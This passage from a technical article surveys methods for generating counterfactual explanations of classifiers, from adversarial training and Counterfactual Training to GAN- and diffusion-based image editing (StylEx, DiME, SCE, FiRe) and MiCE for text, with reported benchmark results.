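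Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. Counterfactuals exist for this classifier, because a search could still turn a picture of a 3 into the most similar picture of a 9, but adversarial examples don't, because it never misclassifies an input. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or not. By this test, an applicant who gets the loan by listing two pets they don't own has tricked the bank, but one who earns more and then repays the loan hasn't.

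Freiesleben also explains why searches on images usually end in misclassified inputs. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be in a region with little training data.

Freiesleben's test determines whether an altered input is an adversarial example, but not whether the change is useful as advice. Suppose a search finds an invisible change that makes the classifier in the first section label the husky in the snow "husky". The new label is correct, so the altered picture isn't an adversarial example in his sense, and it even looks plausible, but the dog's owner still learns nothing about the snow. To be useful as advice, a change has to be one that a person can see and reproduce.

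### Training classifiers to resist small changes

One remedy is to let a generative model, a program that produces realistic pictures, restrict the search. The other is to change the classifier, most often by adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that minimise

E [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

For each training picture, a program first looks for the small change that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that repeated gradient steps find these changes well enough for the training to work.

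In the linear example, the worst small change lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 5.9 for the photograph. A weight on a barely informative pixel increases this drop but does little to help classify the image, so training against such changes tends to remove it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed this with linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where the robust classifier ignored weakly informative pixels that the ordinary one used.

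They also found that the gradients of robust networks line up with edges and other features that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. They then followed the gradient much further than in training, up to 15 times as far on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original for ordinary networks, but often like a picture of another class for robust ones. A user could see what had changed in those pictures, as a counterfactual for an image requires.

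Changing a network's gradients can also make it more robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a network so that its gradients matched the edges in each picture, and this alone produced about 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training.

### Why the gradients become recognisable

Some small changes turn a realistic picture into another realistic picture, while others lead away from anything in the data. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients become recognisable when a model is much less sensitive to the second kind of change than to the first.

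A toy example shows why this matters. Suppose pictures have only two pixels, and in every real picture the two are equally bright. Two models score them as follows:

| Model | Score | Smallest change that adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + x₂ | Brighten both pixels by 0.5 |
| B | 11x₁ − 9x₂ | Brighten the first by 0.054 and darken the second by 0.045 |

Both models give any real picture the same score as each other, so no test on real pictures can distinguish them. But the change for model A is large and produces another possible picture, while the change for model B is a tenth as large and produces a picture that never occurs. Model B's gradient, (11, −9), is the sum of (1, 1), which points towards other real pictures, and (10, −10), which doesn't.

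Robust training penalises both parts of the gradient. Removing (10, −10) doesn't change the score of any real picture, but removing (1, 1) would leave the model unable to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training therefore mainly removes the part that leads away from the data. They prove that, for very small random changes, a model is insensitive in those directions exactly when its gradient points along the data.

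They tested the idea by training networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness. At first, the networks became less sensitive to unrealistic changes but stayed about as sensitive to realistic ones. With still more robustness, they became less sensitive to realistic changes too, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate levels of robustness, judged by their similarity to an image generator's gradients. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

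### What robust classifiers cost

Ignoring patterns that predict the class usually makes a model less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial dataset in which one feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but their average is almost always right. An attacker can reverse that average by changing each of them slightly. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on the original data therefore gets at most 19% right under such an attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

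The loss of accuracy is still large for trained networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models with the same architecture. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Researchers are trying to reduce the loss. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) limits which changes the training may use, so that it doesn't erase meaningful features.

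Robust classifiers also don't necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier's answers matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures designed to set it against another classifier, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. These pictures were deliberately difficult, but 17 other robust models that weren't used to create them also agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other (67% against 81%). A change that switches a robust model's answer from lion to golden retriever may therefore not make the picture look like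 a golden retriever to a person.

A counterfactual from a robust model shows how to change that model's decision, so it may not work on the ordinary classifier that rejected the seller's photograph. Only someone who can replace the classifier with a robust one can use this remedy.

### Counterfactual Training

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use counterfactuals while training the model, so that later searches will return more plausible ones. Each round has four steps:

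1. The program picks some training examples and a target class for each, then searches for counterfactuals by following the gradient.
2. It compares each finished counterfactual with a real example from the target class. It adjusts the model to raise the real example's score for that class and lower the counterfactual's.
3. It also saves an early stage of each search, when no feature has moved by more than ε, and trains the model to keep the original class there.
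4. It combines these adjustments with ordinary training on the correct classes.

In the second step, the program minimises the counterfactual's score minus the real example's. If a counterfactual scores 3 for "approve" and a real approved applicant scores 2, the difference is 1, and training reduces it. This makes an unrealistic profile a less effective way to get approval. The third step is a form of adversarial training that reuses work the search already did.

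The program treats features that people can't change differently. Suppose a refused applicant is 25 and the real approved applicant is 50. Before comparing them, the program sets the approved applicant's age to 25, so the model can't reduce the difference by relying on age. If a feature can only increase, the program does this only when matching the real example would require a decrease. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature, under assumptions that include features varying independently within each class.

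The table compares Counterfactual Training with ordinary training of a small neural network on four real datasets. Each dataset has an age feature, which the search could not change in the last three columns. "Implausibility" is the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. Arrows run from the result for ordinary training to the result for Counterfactual Training.

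| Dataset | Implausibility | Size of the change needed | Valid | Sensitivity to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | No clear change | No clear change | 99% → 70% | 0.74 → 0.48 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 74% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 97% | 0.16 → 0.71 |

A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real examples, showed larger gains in plausibility, from 25% to 63%. The networks also resisted adversarial attacks much better, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

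The gains in actionability are less consistent. On the credit card data, the model stopped using age, but the changes needed became larger and a quarter of the searches failed. On Give Me Some Credit, the changes needed became much smaller, but the model became more sensitive to age. Altmeyer and colleagues measured sensitivity using integrated gradients with a random baseline, and they suggest that the baseline may partly explain the increase. On handwritten digits, the new counterfactuals looked more like real digits, but the required change grew by 35%, probably because small adversarial changes had been enough to alter the ordinary network's prediction.

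Larger changes and more failed searches are partly intended, because the training removes easy but unrealistic routes to approval. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches can recover some of the lost validity. They also acknowledge that the method takes more computing time and works only for classification.

Protecting a feature doesn't stop a model from relying on its proxies. A model that no longer uses age might still use length of credit history, which rises with age and which an applicant can't speed up. The model's owner also decides which features to protect, and Altmeyer and colleagues warn that this power is open to misuse. An owner could steer explanations towards features such as education or type of employment, which disadvantaged groups may find harder to change.

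## Generated images that show the change

Most methods for finding visible changes to a picture don't retrain the classifier. They restrict the search to realistic pictures instead. A generative model G turns a code z, which is a list of numbers, into a picture G(z). The search changes the code rather than the pixels, and looks for

the G(z) closest to x, subject to f(G(z)) = the wanted class

A good generator turns almost any code into a realistic picture, so it can't easily produce the invisible patterns of an adversarial example. The user can compare the generated picture with the original to see what changed.

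### Swapping patches between photographs

An earlier approach took its realistic content from a second photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, explained why a network labelled a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant. They took a photograph that the network did label a cormorant and looked for the smallest part of it that would change the auklet's label. The search has four steps:

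1. Run both photographs through the network's convolutional layers, which turn each one into a grid of cells.
2. Copy one cell of the cormorant's grid over one cell of the auklet's grid, and run the rest of the network on the result. Do this for every pair of cells.
3. Keep the swap that raises the probability of "cormorant" the most.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

Finding each swap on a 14 × 14 grid takes 196 × 196, or 38,416, runs of the network's final layers. Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces the all-or-nothing choice of cells with adjustable weights. On bird photographs, it found the same swaps in 80% of cases.

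For the auklet, the search picked out the beak in both photographs. This is more informative than a saliency map, which might also mark the neck and crown that the two species share. But the swap happens inside the network, so it doesn't produce a photograph. The reader sees two pictures with a box on each and must imagine one bird with the other's beak. Pasting the actual pixels works for simple images like handwritten digits, but a pasted beak may have the wrong size, angle or lighting. *Explaining in Style* notes that patch swapping often gives unrealistic results. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, add that such methods need a large and varied pool of second photographs and frequently fail to find an answer.

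### Training a generator with the classifier

StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style* that could show whether the size of a lion's eyes mattered, redraws the whole picture. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2 controls each picture through a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable property, such as whether a mouth is open.

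An ordinary GAN learns nothing about the classifier, so its coordinates may control properties that the classifier ignores. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in training. For each training picture x, an encoder compresses the picture into a code, and the program adds the classifier's output C(x) to it. Further layers convert both into style coordinates, from which the generator draws a copy x′. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

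Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is low when the discriminator mistakes the copy for a real picture.
- L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator's response to its code smooth.
- L_rec is low when the copy resembles the original in its pixels, in features that match human judgements of similarity, and in the code that the encoder extracts from it.
- L_cls is low when the classifier gives the copy and the original the same output.

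The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a leaf a 90% probability of disease. If it also gives the copy 90%, the term is zero. If the generator leaves out some small brown spots and the copy's probability drops to 50%, the term is 0.51, and training pushes the generator to draw the spots.

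A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. It moves every coordinate up and down on a set of pictures, records the change in the score for the wanted class, and selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. It discards any coordinate that raises the score whether it is moved up or down. Before the next round, it removes the pictures on which the selected coordinate had a large effect. If brown spots explain most of the sick leaves, for example, the next round uses the leaves where something else mattered, such as yellowing.

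To explain the decision on one picture, StylEx can show the coordinates that affect it most when changed separately. It can also add changes one at a time until the decision switches, which helps when no single change is enough. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they switched the label from "sick" to "healthy".

### How well StylEx worked

In a user study, people watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then had to pick which of two more animations showed that attribute. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. When a separate group described the attributes in their own words, everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute that most affected a classifier of apparent age.

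The developers also changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 pictures and counted how often the classifier's decision switched. The table compares StylEx with the same search on a GAN trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Trained with the classifier | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Apparent age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
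| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, because an ordinary GAN already generates the properties that matter. It was essential for retinas, where the signs of disease are small. The ordinary GAN generated only healthy eyes, so no search of its images could have found one that showed disease.

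The low figure for cats and dogs has another cause. The two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are rarely enough. It took 40 attributes to switch the classification of 94% of the pictures, and changing that many comes close to replacing the cat with a dog.

Other methods use a generator already trained for another purpose. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) trained only a small additional network, which predicts how to change the generator's latent code to alter a given attribute. This saves a lot of work, but other attributes often change along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues consider this a strength because related attributes also change together in real faces, but it makes it harder for users to tell which change mattered to the classifier.

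### Steering a diffusion model

Most newer methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. In training, a program mixes each picture x with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture gradually disappears. A neural network learns to undo each step. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, one step at a time.

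To edit an existing photograph, a program adds enough noise to hide the details but not the general layout, then removes it while steering towards the wanted class. At each step, the network suggests a slightly cleaner picture μ, and the program shifts it against the gradient of a loss L:

z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ · ∇L + fresh noise

Σ is the variance of the fresh noise. The loss is high when the classifier gives the wanted class a low probability or when the picture differs too much from the original. The diffusion model keeps correcting anything that doesn't look like a photograph, so an invisible pattern is less likely to remain in the picture.

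Most classifiers are trained only on clean pictures, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solves this with a method called DiME. At every step, DiME removes all the remaining noise to get a clean picture, computes the classifier's gradient on that picture, and applies it to the noisy version. If the finished picture doesn't switch the decision, DiME gives the classifier more weight and starts again.

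DiME is slow because of these repeated clean-ups. It starts at step 60, so it needs 60 denoising steps for the first clean picture, 59 for the next, and so on, which adds up to 1,830. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), estimates the clean picture in one step by subtracting the noise that the network predicts:

estimate of x = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · predicted noise) / √α_t

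The estimate is much cheaper but less accurate, which can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

DVCE, another method from 2022, also makes a single pass. According to Oueslati and colleagues, it combines the classifier's gradient with a distance penalty. It restricts the steering to a cone of directions, which lets it work with classifiers that are not robust.

ACE (2023) starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model as a filter. In each round, it adds noise to the current image, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. It then passes the gradient back through the noise removal, which suppresses changes that the diffusion model would erase. Finally, it restores the original pixels wherever the change was unimportant.

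### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

A diffusion model doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) points out that a classifier's output can fluctuate erratically even among realistic pictures. A search for the smallest realistic change may therefore stop at one of these fluctuations and produce an image that looks almost the same as the original.

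They propose to judge methods by three properties. Fidelity means that the change reflects how the classifier generally behaves. To test it, they train a copy of the classifier from a different random start and check whether the new picture switches the copy's decision too. Sparsity means that few recognisable attributes change:

sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change)

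If hair colour changes by 0.8 and the other attributes by 0.1 on average, sparsity is 0.875. Two counterfactuals for the same picture are diverse if they change different sets of attributes.

Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), has a separate mechanism for each property:

1. It trains a second, smoother model to imitate the classifier, which removes many of the small fluctuations.
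2. It follows the smoother model's gradient through a diffusion model, as ACE does.
3. After each step, it restores the original pixels outside the most important region.
4. It stops when the original classifier's decision switches.
5. It searches again, but blocks the changes it has already used.

SCE switched the decision of a blond-hair classifier in two ways, by darkening the hair and by making the face look more masculine. The second showed that the classifier also relied on gender. SCE's pictures switched the decisions of both the classifier and the copy in 89% of attempts, compared with 59% for DiME, 41% for ACE and 39% for FastDiME. But SCE did worst on a smile classifier, with 75% compared with 97% for ACE.

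Bender and colleagues also tested the method on simple artificial pictures, removing each mechanism in turn. The full method switched the decision in 100% of searches, compared with 2% without the smoother model and 48.5% without the diffusion model. When the diffusion model was removed, fewer than half of the pictures that switched the decision also switched the copy's decision.

SCE is slow. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured about one face every 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. Their own method, DiDAE, produced 12 faces a second. It converts the picture into the internal code of a large pretrained model, makes one calculated change to the code, and lets a diffusion model draw the result. It reverses the sign of a linear score w·z by moving the code z along a chosen direction v:

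change in z = −2 · (w·z) / (w·v) · v

DiDAE turns a score of −1.5 into +1.5 without any search. This works directly only for linear classifiers, so for others DiDAE first fits a linear approximation, similar to a local surrogate but covering all images. On the same kind of network that SCE explained, DiDAE's images passed a similar fidelity test 42% of the time, compared with 92% for SCE's.

### Changing named concepts

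Users of SCE have to work out for themselves what changed. Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, starts from a list of named concepts such as "smiling" and "young". A layer in the middle of the diffusion model's network estimates the probability that each concept is present, and the rest of the network uses these estimates to remove the noise. To get a counterfactual, the user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model completes the image.

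C-VCE exaggerates the effect of the setting to make it visible. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts and once with its own estimates, and combines the predictions with a weight w:

(1 + w) · (prediction with the user's concepts) − w · (prediction with its own)

With w = 3, a difference of 0.1 between the two predictions becomes 0.4. A gradient map marks the regions that matter to the concept, and the program keeps the rest of the picture close to the original.

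Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed pictures. They used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes.

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Switched a separate classifier's decision | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average change per pixel | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Still recognisable as the same person | 94.5% | 95.1% |
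| Face detector found no face | 2.4% | 3.8% |

C-VCE changed the pictures 31% less than L-DVCE while switching nearly as many decisions, and it avoided the glowing teeth that L-DVCE often produced. But the classifier that steers C-VCE is part of the generator, so the pictures show which changes make that combined model label a face as smiling. They are not direct evidence about a separate classifier, such as the one that rejected the seller's photograph. The comparison covers only faces, and the method needs a labelled list of concepts before training.

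### Refining at one noise level

The other diffusion methods pass through many noise levels. At high noise, edits spread over the whole picture, and at low noise there is little room for a meaningful change. FiRe, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, introduced, stays at one intermediate level. It mixes 60% of the original picture with 40% noise and then repeats the following steps up to 15 times:

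1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for the current clean picture and select the most important region, such as the top 5% of pixels for a smile.
2. Adjust the noisy picture in this region, and in any region selected earlier, to raise the probability of the wanted class.
3. Predict a clean picture from the noisy one in a single step, with a network trained for this purpose.
4. Blend the selected region into the original photograph with soft edges.
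5. Stop if the classifier gives the wanted class a probability of at least 85%.

FiRe therefore uses a feature attribution only to find where to make a change, which is the one thing attributions can often show. The generator and the classifier's gradient then determine what to put there.

The adjustments get larger in later rounds and smaller as the probability approaches 85%, which prevents needless changes to easy pictures. FiRe switched 87% of decisions about smiles in high-resolution portraits with 20% noise and 99.9% with 80% noise, but the higher noise level also changed more attributes and made the pictures less realistic.

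Zeng and colleagues compared FiRe with earlier methods on a CelebA smile classifier. In the table, the realism score (FID) measures how much the generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. The last column measures how strongly the edit shifts the classifier's output, so higher is better.

| Method | Decision switched | Realism score | Attributes changed | Shift in output |
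|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 3.12 | 0.45 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

*MaskDiME* (2026) also uses the classifier's gradients to choose where to edit, but it goes through the usual series of noise levels. FiRe produced images of similar quality three times as fast, with an eighth of the computation. It generated 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. However, FiRe first needs a generator trained for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

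FiRe also scored highest on realism for chest X-rays where the edit should remove a pacemaker, which a disease classifier might use as a shortcut. It did less well on the strength of the shift because it stops at the first sufficient change.

None of these columns measures fidelity in Bender and colleagues' sense. A picture can switch the decision, look realistic and change few attributes, yet depend on a quirk of one network. In Bender and colleagues' tests, DiME and FastDiME switched every decision about smiles, but only 91% and 78% of their pictures also switched the copy's decision. Zeng and colleagues didn't report this test for FiRe.

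Another weakness of the realism score is that it doesn't involve the classifier, and a counterfactual nearly identical to its original scores well almost automatically. The count of changed attributes relies on another network to recognise them. Jeanneret and colleagues showed that such a network can confuse attributes that often occur together, which gives a false impression of how well a method isolates one change.

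### Whose habits the picture shows

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods explain one black box with another. A change in the picture may come from the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned representation of a normal picture, or the search procedure, and the user can't easily tell which.

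The wolves and huskies from the first section show how this could hide a flaw. Suppose one classifier uses only the snow and another uses only the animal. A generator trained on those photographs, which include no huskies in snow and no wolves without it, may turn a wolf into a husky by changing both the animal and the ground. Both classifiers would then switch their decision, so they would get the same convincing counterfactual. An engineer who saw a husky on grass would have no reason to suspect that the first classifier doesn't use the animal.

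Oueslati and colleagues observed this tendency in C-VCE. They tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that rarely occurs in CelebA. L-DVCE switched the classifier's decision to "beard" in 74.8% of cases, sometimes by pasting on unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE switched it in 1.3% of cases and otherwise left the face almost unchanged. When they changed "female" to "male", C-VCE removed make-up but kept long hair, which some men in the data have.

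They present this as respect for the data, and it does prevent implausible pictures. But someone auditing a gender classifier may want to know whether a beard alone would change its prediction. C-VCE would rarely show that, and if make-up disappears along with other features, the auditor can't tell which of them mattered.

Bender and colleagues conclude that correctly revealing what the classifier uses matters more than how good the generated image looks. Kelly and colleagues do not use a generator at all. To find out what would make a classifier label a brain scan "tumour", their method takes the most similar scan that the classifier already labels "tumour" and finds the pixels responsible for that label. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the original scan towards those values, and increases the shift or the rectangle until the label changes.

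The resulting images stay closer to the original scan than those from the generative methods Kelly and colleagues tested. They may not look like a real tumour, but the researchers consider this useful because it can expose a classifier fault, where a small, medically meaningless change makes it report a tumour. These images don't serve a patient or doctor who wants to see what a tumour would look like.

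### Bringing the classifier back in

One way to answer the objection is to train the generator with the classifier, as StylEx does. This can restore details that an ordinary generator omits, as in the retinal pictures, but it doesn't necessarily separate features that always occur together. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, a copy that reproduces both the wolf and the snow satisfies the classifier term in the training loss, whichever of the two the classifier uses.

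Training with the classifier can also bring back adversarial examples. Chowdhury and colleagues found that when they rewarded their generator for staying close to the original picture, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's decision. They replaced this reward with one that ties distances between pictures to distances in the classifier's internal features.

Mirror-CFE uses the classifier's features as its code. It treats the decision boundary as a mirror and moves the picture's features in a straight line through the boundary to their reflection on the other side. The two classes are equally likely at the boundary, and their probabilities have swapped by the time the features reach the reflection. The path depends only on the classifier. A generator then draws pictures for points along the whole path, so a user can watch a 4 gradually turn into a 9 and see when the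 classifier changes its answer.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: it must be realistic, similar pictures must also get the new class, and the change must point straight across the local decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for photographs, so the paper uses a retrained copy of the classifier, as Bender and colleagues do.

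A retrained copy is a useful but imperfect check. Some adversarial patterns fool several networks, so a picture can pass without showing a meaningful change. The check can also reject a picture that correctly shows a quirk of the original classifier if the copy lacks that quirk.

### Planting a flaw and repairing it

Tests with known answers provide stronger evidence. Bender and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers on misleading data, so they knew which flaw a good counterfactual should reveal:

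- In the first test, a small copyright tag appeared in the corner of many portraits, mostly those of smiling people.
- In the second, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background usually gave the answer away.
- In the third, all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

They then used the counterfactuals to repair each classifier. If a picture switched the decision from "smiling" to "not smiling" but the person was still smiling, a simulated teacher marked it as false. The program added this picture to the training data with its original label, "smiling", and retrained the classifier. This teaches the classifier to ignore whatever the counterfactual changed. The researchers measured the improvement as

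gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

on test data without the misleading pattern. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, half the errors have gone and the gain is 50%.

This test addresses the objection. If a generator always changed the smile and the tag together, the teacher would find no false counterfactuals to use in the repair. A high gain therefore shows that the pictures exposed the flaw by changing the tag without changing the smile.

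In the table, "switched both" is the share of attempts that switched both the classifier and a retrained copy.

| Test | Measure | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | Switched both | 19.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 94.0% |
| | Gain | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Square | Switched both | 3.4% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% |
| | Gain | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Tissue samples | Switched both | 16.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
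| | Gain | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

SCE did best in every row, and the older methods often made no useful difference. DiME switched the classifier's decision in 88.5% of the portraits with the tag, but few of those pictures also switched the copy's decision, and the repair removed only 3% of the errors. A high rate of switched decisions is therefore poor evidence that a counterfactual is informative.

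SCE's advantage was much smaller on the tissue samples, the most realistic of the three tests. It also shrank when the researchers replaced the portrait classifier with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. SCE's gain fell from 69.6% to 30.9%, though the next best method, ACE, reached only 16.0%.

Bender and Morik ran similar repairs with DiDAE's faster counterfactuals, on data where the misleading pattern held for 98% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the square test rose from 51.1% to 91.9%. For blond hair, where the misleading pattern was gender, it rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%. The best alternative repair reached 78.6% on the square test and 77.5% for blond hair.

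The teacher in these experiments always knew the right answer, but a person might overlook a small change or misjudge whether it should matter. The researchers also chose which flaws to plant, and nobody knows how often the same methods would reveal a flaw that no one suspects.

### Whether a person could make the change

A generated picture shows where the change is, what it looks like and which changes go together, so it supplies much of what a saliency map lacks. It doesn't show whether anyone could make the change. Someone who wants an age classifier to change its answer can put on glasses but can't reshape their face, and a bird can't grow another species' beak.

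Medical images need particularly careful interpretation. StylEx can show a diseased retina without its signs of disease, and FiRe can show a chest without a pacemaker, but neither image describes a treatment. *Explaining in Style* stresses that its changes alter the classifier's output and don't necessarily alter the true condition. For example, hiding the signs of disease from the camera would make the classifier label the eye healthy without curing the patient.

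Photographers have more control, because they can often take the picture again. If a counterfactual shows the seller's product against a plain background, the seller can photograph it against a sheet of white paper. But the new photograph will differ from the generated one in many small ways, so if the counterfactual only just crosses the decision boundary, the new photograph may not. FiRe's target of 85% leaves some margin, though a classifier can assign high confidence to one picture and classify a similar one differently. The seller should run the classifier on the new photograph before relying on it.

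The methods for tabular data accept a list of permitted changes, but most image methods have no equivalent. Two come close. C-VCE lets users choose which concept to change, so a website could offer "background" and "lighting" and leave out "age". Kelly and colleagues' method lets users confine the change to a chosen region. Someone still has to decide which concepts or regions a person can control. Changing one part of a real scene may also affect others. For example, moving a lamp to brighten the background also changes the shadows on the product.

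Sellers usually can't run these searches themselves. DiME, ACE, SCE and FiRe all need gradients from the classifier or an imitation of it, and StylEx needs the classifier throughout training. The website that owns the classifier could produce the pictures and send one with each rejection. At FiRe's speed this would take less than a second per photograph, once the website had trained a generator on pictures like its own.

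## Highlighted words and rewritten sentences

Searching for a change to a text is harder than searching for a change to a table or a photograph, because a word can't change slightly. A borrower's income can rise by a dollar and a pixel can get slightly brighter, but "dull" has to become a different word, such as "slow" or "lively".

A language model represents each word, or piece of a longer word, as an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A program can compute the gradient of the output with respect to these numbers, but the gradient rarely points to another real word. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "dull" is at (1, 1), and the gradient of a film review's positive score there is (2, 0). A short step along the gradient leads to (1.2, 1), where there is no word and the nearest one is still "dull". A long step leads to (3, 1), where the nearest word might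 be "loud", but the gradient at "dull" doesn't reliably predict the score of a word that far away.

Researchers therefore usually keep the size of each word's gradient and ignore its direction, as *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) explains. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) points out that integrated gradients use points between a word and its baseline that may lie far from any real word. The method in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) chooses points closer to real words, so that it doesn't compute gradients for inputs unlike any the model has seen. This gives the scores a better basis, but each word still gets only one.

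LIME deletes words, which often breaks the sentence. Deleting the last word of "The film was not dull" leaves "The film was not", and deleting "not" reverses the meaning.

### A highlight without a replacement

Suppose a classifier labels hotel reviews "positive" if it gives them a probability of at least 50%. These probabilities are invented:

| Review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The room was warm. | 45% |
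| The room was. | 60% |
| The room was hot. | 30% |
| The room was cosy. | 90% |
| The room was pleasantly warm. | 85% |

Deleting "warm" raises the probability by 15 percentage points, so an attribution based on deletion gives the word a score of −15 and highlights it. The score would be the same however the classifier responded to "hot" or "cosy", so it doesn't show which replacement would help. The attribution also can't highlight "pleasantly", because that word isn't in the review.

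When there are more than two possible answers, even which words to edit depends on the answer the user wants. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is "the drawer". Removing "not" would change the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" would change it to "in the laundry hamper".

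### MiCE step by step

MiCE's editor is T5, a language model that fills in blanks. To train it, MiCE blanks out 20% to 55% of each training text, choosing the words with the largest gradients, and puts the text's label in front. By learning to restore the missing words, T5 learns which words go with which label.

To change a classifier's decision on a new text, MiCE then takes these steps:

1. It ranks the words by the size of their gradients.
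2. It blanks out a share of the text, starting with the highest-ranked words, and puts the wanted label in front.
3. The editor fills in the blanks in 15 different ways.
4. The classifier scores each version.
5. MiCE tries larger or smaller shares, up to 55%, to find a small one that still changes the decision.
6. If nothing works, it keeps the three best versions and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

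As in FiRe, the attribution determines where to edit, the generator supplies the replacement, and the classifier checks the result.

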